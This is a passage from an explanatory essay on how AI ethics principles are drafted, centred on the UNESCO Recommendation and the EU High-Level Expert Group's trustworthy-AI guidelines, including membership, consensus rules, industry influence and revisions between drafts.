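# How AI ethics principles are drafted, and the values they leave unresolved

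## What AI ethics principles are and how a text moves from mandate to adoption

AI ethics principles are general norms about how people should build and use artificial intelligence, such as "prevent harm" or "explain automated decisions". Since about 2016, governments, international bodies, universities, companies and campaign groups have published well over a hundred sets of principles, under names like guidelines, charter, declaration and recommendation. Almost none are legally binding. Any effect they have comes from shaping what officials, companies and the public expect of AI.

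Much of the work of writing such a text is choosing between phrases that look interchangeable but can change whom the text protects. One draft on AI was meant for the conference of non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, a human rights body of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. A reviewer wrote in the margin that the Council's standard is gender equality and that "referencing only women and men is a backslide on existing standards". "Women and men" gives someone checking an AI system two groups to compare. "Gender equality" may cover only those two groups or may also protect transgender and non-binary people. States disagree about which, so drafters who choose that phrase may leave others to decide whom the text protects.

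### The basic terms

A principle is a norm about conduct, while a value is the good that the norm serves. "Ask before using someone's data" is a principle, and autonomy is one value behind it. Drafters often mix up the two words, and researchers have had to do the same. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), for example, counted as a principle any value, goal, commitment or right listed in a text.

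The practice of presenting ethics as a short list of principles comes largely from medicine. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built biomedical ethics around beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice, and an influential early framework for AI added a fifth principle, explicability. Critics object that AI developers, unlike doctors, do not form a profession with patients and a shared aim of healing. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, accepts this but thinks it does not count against applying the principles to AI. On Beauchamp's account, they belong to a "common morality" that applies to all human conduct, so they apply to developers whether or not developers resemble doctors. This defence works only if people agree on the substance of the principles as well as their names.

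Four values recur in what follows:

- **Human rights** are entitlements that every person holds, above all against the state. A welfare office puts them at risk if its software stops a family's payments and nobody will hear an appeal.
- **The common good** is what benefits a community as a whole, though theorists dispute whether it is more than the sum of the members' interests. A navigation app serves it by sending some drivers down a slower road so that the whole city's traffic moves faster.
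- **Individual autonomy** is a person's ability and entitlement to make decisions about their own life. A video app that plays the next episode unasked, and buries the setting that stops it, wears this away.
- **Gender equality** means equal rights, treatment and opportunities for women and men, with the dispute over gender identity just described. A hiring tool that learned from ten years of mostly male recruits, and now ranks women's CVs lower, violates it on any reading.

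Soft law is an agreed text that states norms without binding anyone legally. By contrast, the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies and governments directly. Consensus means adopting a text without a vote because no participant objects strongly enough to block it. It is weaker than unanimity, since a state can record a reservation about a paragraph and still let the text pass.

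### Four texts

The AI HLEG, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, wrote the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019). The group called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and based the ethical part on four principles grounded in human rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It published a self-assessment checklist in 2020.

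The Université de Montréal issued the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2018. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 leading guidelines and found that the Declaration was the only one to address democratic control of AI and the only one to forbid imposing particular lifestyles on people.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market democracies, adopted its *Recommendation on AI* in 2019 and revised it in May 2024. It was the first intergovernmental text on AI, and the G20 group of large economies based its own AI principles on it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 38 OECD members and eight other states have signed up. Signing is only a political commitment to make best efforts.

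The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. In the preamble, UNESCO names human dignity, human rights and gender equality among its central concerns. The United States was not then a member and attended the negotiations as an observer, so Golpayegani and colleagues slightly overstate the consensus when they call the Recommendation the only AI document agreed by all recognised countries.

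### From mandate to adoption

The usual sequence has eight steps: mandate, drafting group, first text, consultation, revision, negotiation, adoption and follow-up. The UNESCO Recommendation is a convenient example because it went through all eight and the dates are on record.

The mandate came in November 2019, when UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, decided to have a global standard on AI ethics. According to UNESCO's *Intergovernmental Meeting related to the draft Recommendation*, the conference also decided in advance that the standard would be a recommendation, which in UNESCO's usage is not binding. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed the AHEG, a group of 24 specialists, to draft it. UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* emphasizes the environment and the needs of the global south in its account of the group's brief. The group worked online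 because of the pandemic and produced an initial version by early May. After consultation and revision, it delivered UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September.

Independent experts had controlled the wording up to this point. Member states then sent written comments, and the Director-General prepared a new draft in response. Technical and legal experts nominated by the states took over, negotiating online from 26 to 30 April and 21 to 25 June 2021 with 49 observers present, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The version they agreed on the last day, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), still had blanks for the date and number of the adopting session. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation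 that November, two years after ordering it. UNESCO asked member states to apply the text voluntarily, through legislation or other measures.

Few texts pass through every stage. Roughly, the three main kinds differ like this:

| Step | Expert text | State-negotiated text | Company text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A public body or university commissions it | Member states decide to have one | Management decides, usually in private |
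| Drafting group | Appointed experts | Appointed experts or the organisation's staff | Employees |
| First text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consultation | Usually | Varies; sometimes only states comment | Usually skipped |
| Revision | Yes | Yes | Internal |
| Negotiation between governments | Skipped | Yes | Skipped |
| Adoption | The group signs off, the commissioning body publishes | States adopt it formally, often by consensus | Management publishes it |
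| Follow-up | Often skipped, unless someone takes the text up | Voluntary action by states | At the company's discretion |

The EU guidelines and the Montreal Declaration belong in the first column, the OECD and UNESCO texts in the second. A national government's principles usually resemble an expert text. Australia's eight voluntary principles of 2019, for example, went through public consultation but needed no other country's agreement. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), a study of the instruction files that programmers write for AI coding agents, later used these principles to decide which instructions count as ethical. It used them rather than the EU guidelines because each principle fits into one short statement.

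Skipping steps makes a text quick to produce and easy to keep short. Hagendorff counted 75 words in Microsoft's principles, 441 in the OpenAI Charter, and more than 108,000 in the longest text he compared, from the engineers' association IEEE. Because a short list contains little detail, it gives people little to object to and engineers little help in deciding what to do.

### Counting the principles

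By 2019 there were enough of these texts for researchers to start surveying them. The best-known survey, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covered 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016, and sorted their vocabulary into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. People usually cite the paper for a "global convergence" on these five principles, which meant that each appeared in more than half the documents. No principle appeared in all 84. The sample was also geographically limited. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 documents, and no African or South American country appeared on its own.

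The remaining six were beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). The researchers counted "common good" under beneficence, together with well-being and peace, and "equality" under justice and fairness, so their figures cannot show how many texts mention the common good or gender equality, two of the values in question here.

Hagendorff took a smaller sample of 21 texts, keeping only those that had mattered in international debate. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them, and human autonomy in seven. A category combining the common good, sustainability and well-being appeared in 15, or 71%, compared with 49% for the nearest category in the earlier survey. Some of the gap must come from the choice of categories. Another weakness is that five of the 21 texts come from just two organisations. Three are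 annual reports of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, and two are versions of the IEEE text. Hagendorff's most useful observation, which doesn't depend on exact counts, is that the most common principles are the ones for which engineers already have technical fixes, such as tools that measure bias.

Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers divided up the first reading, and one person then reread all 200 to keep the coding consistent. They identified seventeen principles, and the most common were much the same as before, with the addition of reliability and safety (78%). They also showed that the boom was short, with 129 of the documents dating from 2017 to 2019 and 61 from 2018 alone. About 98% were soft law, 2% offered practical tools, and about two thirds named no authors, so readers can't check who helped write them. The category for autonomy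 also included democratic values and "technological sovereignty", so it grouped a government's wish to stop depending on foreign chips with a patient's wish to refuse an automated diagnosis.

Reviews differ on how many principles AI ethics guidelines share. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) tabulates earlier reviews, in which the number of "converging" principles ranges from three to ten. A more recent preprint, *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, reports transparency in 82.5% of 200 guidelines, fairness in 75.5% and children's rights in only 6%. The preprint is probably a second analysis of the documents Corrêa and colleagues studied, rather than independent confirmation of their findings. Its sample size, seventeen categories and 78% figure for reliability all match theirs, although it gives 46 countries where they give 37.

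Newer work has moved from counting principles to studying language. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics*, considered 730 documents and kept 436 that were in English, accessible, about AI ethics, and prescriptive but not binding. In the most recent of these studies, Golpayegani and colleagues examined only 13 texts from international bodies, dated 2018 to 2025. They coded six by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The main wave of principle-writing is over, at least in Europe, where they saw EU documents shift from the vocabulary of ethics to that of compliance and risk management around the AI Act.

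### Same words, different meanings

These surveys all count words or themes, and a shared word is weak evidence of a shared view. Golpayegani and colleagues describe this as "same terminology, different values". Transparency is the most popular principle, but Jobin and colleagues found that some drafters wanted developers to disclose source code, others the limits of a system, and others who had invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. An audit lets an outsider contradict the developer, whereas a technical explanation tool usually stays under the developer's control.

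Texts in the same survey also differ on what autonomy means. Some treat it as a positive freedom, the freedom to flourish, and others as freedom from manipulation or surveillance. A health app that repeatedly pushes its users to exercise might count as supporting autonomy in the first sense and violating it in the second.

The term "human-centred" is even looser. Corrêa and colleagues give two definitions, one asking for technology that benefits "the people" and the other for AI that fits the norms and values of "your user group". Under the second definition, software that screens tenants would have to fit the norms and values of landlords, because they are its users.

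Drafters can converge on words without converging on substance for two ordinary reasons. They borrow from each other, as the G20 did from the OECD, so the number of documents that use a word can overstate the number of independent judgements behind it. Vague words also commit their signatories to little. Gornet and colleagues found a sign of this in their statistics. Technical, regulatory and business documents use recognisably different vocabularies across the whole corpus, and the same divisions remain among only the documents that mention transparency. Because all three groups use the word, readers can't infer anything about a document's writers from its presence.

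A company can also write about how AI should behave without calling it ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found a form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website, while mentions of safety peaked at nearly 700. The study concludes that ethics plays a mostly rhetorical part there, though the pattern could also reflect a change of label. Either way, a search for "ethics" would miss most of what the company publishes about how its systems should behave.

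Two texts can agree on a definition without specifying who has to act on it. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025), a linguistic study of 6,935 statements in 87 guidelines, found that developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) were among the actors the guidelines invoked most often, but that their responsibility for acting was overwhelmingly implied rather than stated. A typical guideline sentence, such as "Systems should be fair", doesn't specify who must make them fair.

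Lists of principles also tend to leave the principles unranked. Jobin and colleagues note that removing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, which conflicts with giving people more control over their data to protect privacy and autonomy. Two drafting groups that both endorse fairness and privacy can therefore give a hospital opposite advice on whether to record its patients' ethnicity.

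## Setting the mandate, the members and the decision rule

Whoever orders a set of AI principles has to decide before drafting starts whether the text will bind anyone, who will write it, how the writers will resolve disagreements, and how long they have. The European Commission made most of these decisions for the EU guidelines in the first half of 2018. Outsiders can follow its choices fairly closely because the Commission published its terms and several members of the AI HLEG later described the work in public.

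### A voluntary text

In March 2018, the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* asked one group for both ethics guidelines and recommendations on AI policy, and stated that neither would commit the Commission to any follow-up.

A voluntary text has advantages. Experts can write one without waiting for a parliament, ask for more than the law does, and revise it when the technology changes. Nathalie Smuha, the group's coordinator at the Commission, adds in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that expert groups have no power to make binding rules. People who wanted a law were therefore wrong to direct their complaints to the group.

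The case for binding rules is that a company can ignore a voluntary text without legal penalty. In slides for a European Parliament event, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, defined "ethics washing" as cultivating ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). The group's timetable offers some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late. The delay was short, though, as the group published its policy recommendations in June 2019. These included considering mandatory traceability and auditability for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

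A voluntary mandate can also make drafters less precise, because nobody will enforce what they write. The voluntary guidelines list seven requirements for AI systems. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), the Commission used only five of them in its proposed law, and explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being was "too vague for a legal act".

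### Choosing the members

The Commission planned a group of up to 30 and invited three kinds of member. Some would sit in a personal capacity and had to act independently and in the public interest. Others would represent an interest shared by several organisations. The rest would be organisations, such as companies, trade unions, universities and religious bodies, which nominated their own representatives. About 500 candidates applied. The head of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, chose the members, and the group ended up with 52 from 28 countries.

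Independent experts are easier for the public to trust, but most people who know AI well have a stake in it. Representatives of organisations know how those organisations work and may persuade them to comply afterwards. Smuha gives this as a reason for including companies, since the guidelines would rely on companies following them voluntarily. The drawback is that companies then help write the rules for their own conduct.

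Published breakdowns of the group's membership differ. The table includes one from *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response by the Zurich ethicist Michele Loi and others to the draft guidelines.

| Source | Business | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | 23 | 19 | 10 | not separate | 52 |
| Loi | 24 | 17 | 5 | 6 | 52 |
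| EUobserver | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 56 |

Klöver and Fanta also count 23 members from companies, such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and adding the trade associations brings their total to 26, half of the 52 members. Some of the variation in the civil society column probably comes from public bodies, such as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which Metzinger had to fit into one of three categories. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, complained in *Laying down the law on AI* of "a majority of business representatives", but none of these counts puts business above half.

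EUobserver's total of 56 most likely includes everyone who held one of the 52 seats at some point. The official register entry, preserved in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), still listed 52 members when the Commission last updated it in September 2019, but some members had been replaced by then. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, left in October 2018. The European Trade Union Confederation joined only when one of its member unions gave up a place. EUobserver also lists BMW, which was among the first members in VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* but not among those named in the April 2019 guidelines. Turnover could also explain why VentureBeat reported 22 women out of 52, or 42%, while Smuha gives 44%, which would be 23.

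Klöver and Fanta counted only four specialists in ethics among the members, and Metzinger likewise counted four philosophers. A Commission spokesperson told EUobserver that the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics". This is true, but the Commission itself chose to ask the same people for ethics guidelines and for advice on policy and investment, which gave it a reason to appoint many companies and few ethicists. EUobserver also reports that, according to internal documents, officials at first planned for more civil society members and fewer corporate ones.

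### Conflicts of interest

Only people who applied to sit in a personal capacity had to declare their interests. Exempting company representatives makes some sense, because their interest is clear from their employer's name. An academic's title doesn't show who pays for the research, so the declarations matter most for academics.

EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members were affiliated with institutions that had funding ties to large technology companies. The Oxford ethicist Luciano Floridi headed a laboratory with funding from Google and Microsoft. Andrea Renda held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group. Both denied any conflict. Floridi said funders had no influence on his research or advice, and Renda said Google had played no part in his selection for the chair and had never interfered in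 his work.

They may well be right about themselves. Mohamed Abdalla, a Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, describes how funding can shape expert opinion without anyone being dishonest or changing their mind. Academics who are critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for the posts those companies fund, so friendly views become over-represented among academics and advisers. If this is how influence works, asking each expert whether their funder interfered will miss it. A convenor would have to look at the balance of funding across the whole group.

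The Commission made that difficult by refusing a request for the experts' declarations of interest on the ground that they contained personal data. In March 2026 the researcher Manon Sebah asked for them again, along with minutes of the selection meetings, in *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*. The Commission missed both of its deadlines before replying.

### Consensus and the power to block

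The European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* required the group to adopt texts by consensus "as far as possible". If that failed, a simple majority would decide, and members who voted against or abstained could attach a statement of their reasons.

Majority voting is faster and allows sharper wording, but members who lose the vote may disown the result, which is a serious problem for a text that depends on voluntary compliance. Consensus secures everyone's support, but it gives the most power to whoever is most willing to leave. A majority of 52 is 27, so the 26 business members could not have won a vote on their own, but by voting together they could have blocked any proposal.

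Consensus makes it much easier to remove a passage than to add one, because a few determined members can withhold their agreement until the passage goes. Smuha argues that consensus prevented any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others, but this is true only of adding text. Metzinger says that industry representatives got the term "red lines" (uses of AI that a text rules out whatever their benefits) removed by threatening to walk out. Klöver and Fanta report that two academic members, Floridi and Virginia Dignum, also threatened to withdraw, over a section on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness, and that the section then shrank to a footnote.

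Every member signed and nobody wrote a dissent, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The first page of the guidelines has a notice that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them. After signing, Metzinger published an article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, describing the text as "a compromise of which I am not proud" but still the best in the world on its subject. Members also had reason to avoid a public break because they still had to negotiate the policy recommendations with each other.

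### Nine months

The AI HLEG first met in late June 2018. It had to publish a draft by the end of the year and deliver the final guidelines in March 2019. Smuha mentions another Commission expert group, on digital change in the labour market, which also had nine months but only nine members. The AI HLEG had 52 members and also had to write a second report. It met nine times in person, and Loi's response reports complaints that members had to work in 14 groups meeting in parallel.

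The group had reasons to hurry, since other governments were writing their own principles, companies were already using AI in questionable ways, and the group could revise its text later. The deadline did the most harm to the checklist at the end of the guidelines. Members had wanted to test it on real cases before publishing it but ran out of time, so they persuaded the European Commission to run a pilot with outside organisations until December 2019. The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, and the final checklist came out in July 2020.

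A short deadline also makes it hard to change the basic idea of a text once a draft exists. The December draft was already about "trustworthy AI". Loi and his co-authors asked what "trustworthy" added to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether people were meant to trust the system or the people behind it. Metzinger thought the idea was "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy. The group added a paragraph explaining that the term also covered the people and organisations around a system, and used it again in its policy recommendations. The OECD adopted it too, unsurprisingly, since its expert group included several AI HLEG members and the Commission.

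The consultation ended on 1 February and the final text was due on 20 March, so a critic who wanted a different foundation was asking for a new document in under seven weeks. None of this proves that the deadline was to blame, because most members may simply have liked the phrase.

### One word, two disciplines

Mixing disciplines was supposed to make the guidelines practical, since an ethicist can explain why autonomy matters and an engineer knows how a developer could protect it. Smuha says that the members gradually found a shared language, and that "bias", for example, had meant different things to computer scientists and ethicists.

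A made-up case shows how far apart the meanings can be. Suppose software advises a parole board on 100 men, 50 of whom would reoffend, and 100 women, 20 of whom would. Its predictions are perfect, and the board releases the 50 men and 80 women it clears. A statistician would find no bias because the software makes no errors. An ethicist might still object that men are much less likely to be released. The board could release 65 people from each group, but it would free 15 men who would reoffend and hold 15 women who would not.

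The December draft defined bias as "a prejudice for or against something or somebody". Loi objected that some bias is unavoidable whenever a decision rests on statistical predictions and the groups differ in the trait being predicted. Loi also cited a mathematical proof that certain reasonable tests of equal treatment can be met together only by making predictions less reliable for one group than for another. Loi recommended choosing openly which biases to accept and which to correct, instead of aiming to "get rid of bias".

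Deciding by consensus discourages that kind of choice. The final guidelines call for "the avoidance of unfair bias", which the statistician and the ethicist can both sign while disagreeing about the parole board. Loi found a similar problem in the draft's demand that the "positives and negatives resulting from AI be evenly distributed", which doesn't specify among whom, or what would count as even. A group could check whether it really agrees by working through a case with numbers before settling on a principle. That takes time and may expose a disagreement the group can't resolve before its deadline.

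A mixed group can also lack relevant expertise. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, pointed out that the AI HLEG had no academic expert on data protection, although AI depends heavily on personal data.

### Smaller groups and national routes

Other bodies made different choices, especially about who had the last word.

| Text | Who chose the drafters | Drafters | Who approved it |
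|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | A Commission department | 52 members, about half from business | The group itself |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | The Director-General | 24 experts, with regional balance | Member states |
| German Data Ethics Commission's opinion, 2019 | Two federal ministries | 16 experts | The commission itself |
| Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, 2019 | The Cabinet Office | A council with members from universities and companies | A council of ministers |
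| Australia's AI ethics principles, 2019 | The industry department | Researchers at the national science agency | The government |

UNESCO's AHEG wrote its first version in about six weeks. It had fewer than half as many members as the AI HLEG, and governments had yet to negotiate the text. Regional balance was a sensible priority in choosing members, because nearly every country would have to accept the text, but it does not ensure a balance between companies and their critics.

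When drafters approve their own text, as in Germany and the EU, no minister can weaken it at the last moment, but no government has committed itself to it either. When ministers approve the text, as in Japan, it has more political weight, but drafters may avoid anything ministers would reject. A research agency wrote Australia's first draft, so companies and campaigners commented through the consultation rather than as members of the drafting group. This is quick, but outsiders can't block the text or formally dissent from it.

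A government can also turn to a body that already exists. The German Ethics Council took up a request in October 2020 from the president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, to write about the ethics of relations between humans and machines. The council already had its members, so nobody could choose them for that question.

The Commission has since tried to separate experts from interested parties. In June 2026, it appointed a panel of 60 independent experts and a separate advisory forum to help enforce the AI Act (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It can dismiss panel members who stop meeting the independence requirements (European Commission, 2025). These bodies advise on a law and don't draft ethics texts, but the Commission could have made the same separation in 2018.

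Separating the two on official panels doesn't keep companies out of drafting elsewhere. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes industry dominance in the private organisations that write technical standards for the AI Act. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports a similar charge by the same group and its German counterpart, LobbyControl, about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both complaints come from the same organisation, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, so they are not independent of each other.

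### Did industry dominate the EU group?

Pachl, a member of the AI HLEG, called it "too industry-dominated". She argued that the software company SAP was in effect present three times: through its own AI expert, through the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and through the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. She also said that industry members, above all DIGITALEUROPE's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, played down the risks of AI in discussion. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl praised "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group".

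Smuha replies that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points, such as whether to include a principle of beneficence or to mention artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The dispute over long-term risks supports this, because it set Floridi and Dignum against Metzinger, a fellow academic. Metzinger also drew up the list of red lines with a member from industry, Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando. Another member, Gry Hasselbalch, wrote in *A human centric approach to AI* that public accounts of industry against civil society were far too simple, since each side had competing interests.

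Companies did not always get their way, either. EUobserver reports that other members rejected a proposal by Google's representative to copy part of Google's ethics guidelines into the text. Three of the organisations most worried about industry influence supported the finished guidelines in BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), though only as a beginning.

Still, Smuha's two examples are a poor test of the charge. Companies had little money at stake in whether the guidelines mentioned a hypothetical future technology or a general duty to do good, and much more in bans, compulsory audits and legal liability. A better test would record, for every proposed passage that could have restricted a product or raised a company's costs, who wanted to change it and whether they succeeded. Pachl is right if company members mostly took the same side and the text moved towards them, and Smuha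 is right if they were often divided or lost about as often as they won. The test would also have to sort academics by funding, because the self-selection Abdalla describes could produce a group that leans towards industry even though it rarely splits along sector lines.

Outsiders can't run this test properly. The European Commission (2018) promised to publish the group's minutes and the participants' submissions, but the rules of procedure kept the deliberations confidential, and adoption by consensus left no record of votes. Judging by the public record, Smuha is probably right about the philosophical disputes. Pachl has the better case on red lines, because two members from outside industry separately describe industry pressure to delete the term, and the term disappeared.

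## Writing and revising the European Union guidelines

The AI HLEG published a draft of its guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. In between, it dropped one of its five principles, cut a passage on long-term risks to a few lines and added guidance on what to do when principles conflict. Because the group kept its discussions confidential, comparing the two versions is the best way to check members' later accounts of the process.

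### Writing in subgroups

At its first meeting, in June 2018, the group set up one working group for the guidelines and another for the policy recommendations. In *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*, Sioli, then the Commission's director for AI, says members wanted something simple and practical that would still be recognisably European. The European Commission's *Report of the AI HLEG Workshop on 20 September 2018* (2018) describes the next step, a day of discussion with officials, people on the group's reserve list and a few outside experts.

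Small subgroups then did much of the writing. In slides for the October meeting, the European Commission planned three waves of drafting, the last ending on 3 December. In November, the Commission asked every member to join the core writing team of two subgroups and said it needed "more written contributions".

Writing in parallel is fast, but the pieces may not fit together. Smuha reports that several people who commented on the December draft asked for better integration between its chapters. The main term was also unsettled until late in the drafting. The European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), for 8 November, lists a subgroup on "Trusted AI", but six weeks later the whole draft was about "Trustworthy AI". The terms differ in meaning because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

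The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had three chapters, ordered from abstract to concrete. The first chapter set out rights and principles, the second turned them into ten requirements for AI systems, and the third turned the requirements into questions for developers, such as "Who is accountable if things go wrong?"

The group gave an example of how a right leads to practical guidance. It started with the right to respect for human dignity. Because every human being has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which the group called the principle of autonomy. To make those choices, they need enough information to decide whether to use an AI system, which the group called the value of informed consent. The group used "value" to mean a way of carrying out a principle, rather than the good that the principle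 serves.

### Where the five principles came from

The five principles in the draft were beneficence ("do good"), non-maleficence ("do no harm"), autonomy, justice and explicability. The group took them from AI4People, a project that had merged several earlier lists. These included nine principles from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, and 36 from sources such as the Montreal Declaration, the IEEE text and a report by a UK House of Lords committee. AI4People sorted these principles under the four that Beauchamp and Childress had proposed for medicine, then added explicability to suit AI.

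Writers on AI more often use the term "explainability", meaning that someone can describe how a system reached a decision. AI4People wanted a broader word that also covered accountability. The AI HLEG further justified the principle by arguing that people cannot give informed consent to a system they don't understand. A patient can ask a surgeon to justify an operation and can complain if the surgeon was negligent. If a program rejects someone's loan application, that person also needs an explanation and someone to hold responsible.

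Borrowing a merged list saved time and let the group recognise most of what others had proposed. It also makes the principles look more widely endorsed than they were, because four of AI4People's 13 authors (Floridi, Dignum, Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi) were members of the AI HLEG. The group cited the paper openly, but it was partly adopting its own members' earlier work, and anyone who treats AI4People and the EU guidelines as separate endorsements counts these four people twice.

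The borrowing also fits poorly with the group's description of fundamental rights as the "bedrock" of its principles. The High-Level Expert Group on AI listed five families of rights: dignity; individual freedom; democracy and the rule of law; equality and solidarity; and citizens' rights. It could have derived principles by asking what each family requires of AI, but it took five existing principles and showed only for autonomy how a right leads to it. Beneficence is probably the hardest to derive from rights, because a right usually gives a particular person a claim against someone, while a general duty to do good may not be owed to anyone in particular.

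### The two versions compared

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the final text, which differs from the draft in these main ways:

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes AI trustworthy | Ethical purpose, which includes obeying the law, and technical robustness | Being lawful, ethical and robust |
| Principles | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability | Respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
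| Requirements | Ten | Seven |
| Well-being of society | Under a principle, with no requirement of its own | A requirement, with no principle of its own |
| Worrying uses of AI | In the chapter on rights and principles | In a closing section, with examples of beneficial uses |
| Long-term risks | A subsection with three examples | A short paragraph, with examples in a footnote |
| Conflicts between principles | "No set way" to deal with them | A section on trade-offs |
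| Geographical aim | Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" | All AI used in Europe, wherever its makers are |
| Case studies | Four promised | None |

The group reduced the ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. It combined robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, non-discrimination with accessible design, and human oversight with respect for autonomy. It left transparency and accountability as they were and added a seventh requirement, on societal and environmental well-being.

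The final guidelines separate "lawful" from "ethical" in response to complaints that the draft confused the two. A company could have read the draft as treating data protection law as one ethical consideration to weigh against others. Smuha reports that a small "legal task force" of members went through the whole text to remove such confusion. In the final version, obeying the law is a separate condition, which a company cannot meet by behaving ethically in other respects.

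The missing case studies were a loss. In the draft, the group promised to adapt its checklist to medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and police profiling, but it ran out of time, as it did for testing the checklist. Working through the insurance case, for example, would have forced members to decide whether an insurer may charge people more because software has linked their neighbourhood to accidents, a question that a principle of fairness doesn't settle.

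### What happened to "do good"

Under the principle of beneficence, the group wanted AI to improve individual and collective well-being. Its examples were very broad and included protecting democracy, providing good, cheap public services, meeting the United Nations' development goals and "wealth maximization".

When the group dropped the principle, it moved much of this to the new requirement on well-being. The European Commission's summary of that requirement begins, "AI systems should benefit all human beings, including future generations". The group also added a list of beneficial uses of AI at the end of the guidelines.

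The final guidelines therefore no longer list collective well-being as a principle, but they include it in the part of the text that developers are most likely to use. The draft's checklist followed its ten requirements, none of which was about collective well-being, so a company could have answered every question while hardly thinking about society as a whole. The final checklist follows the seven requirements and includes questions about collective well-being. The Commission later left this requirement out of its proposed law, but it would have had even less to draw on if collective well-being had remained only a principle.

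But the change left a gap in the reasoning. The group presented the seven requirements as following from the four principles, but a duty to benefit all human beings doesn't follow from a duty to prevent harm. A harmless app that helps nobody meets the duty to prevent harm but not the duty to benefit people. Fairness can fill part of the gap, since it covers how benefits are shared, but it doesn't require anyone to produce them.

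The group published no reason for dropping beneficence, although the principle was among its most disputed points. A duty to do good is a heavy demand on someone who makes a chess program. Officials could also use it to justify overriding individuals, for instance by arguing that monitoring everyone's bank account benefits society by catching fraud. On the other hand, the four remaining principles mostly limit what developers may do, so they are little help to a health ministry deciding which AI systems are worth building. Dropping the principle and keeping the requirement was a reasonable compromise for guidelines that mainly address developers.

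### From red lines to critical concerns

Metzinger and Bergmann had the job of proposing red lines. The European Commission's October slides list a session called "Red Lines (Urs & Thomas)", and its agenda for 8 November still uses the name. The draft of 18 December contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and its section on worrying uses of AI is headed "Critical concerns raised by AI".

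The term therefore disappeared before the public saw any version of the text and before the consultation began, so public comments can't explain the deletion. Klöver and Fanta, who broke the story, describe the term as missing from the final version, which makes the earlier deletion easy to miss.

The subjects survived. Klöver and Fanta name four areas that Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out: research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. All four are in the draft as critical concerns, but the High-Level Expert Group on AI qualified each of them:

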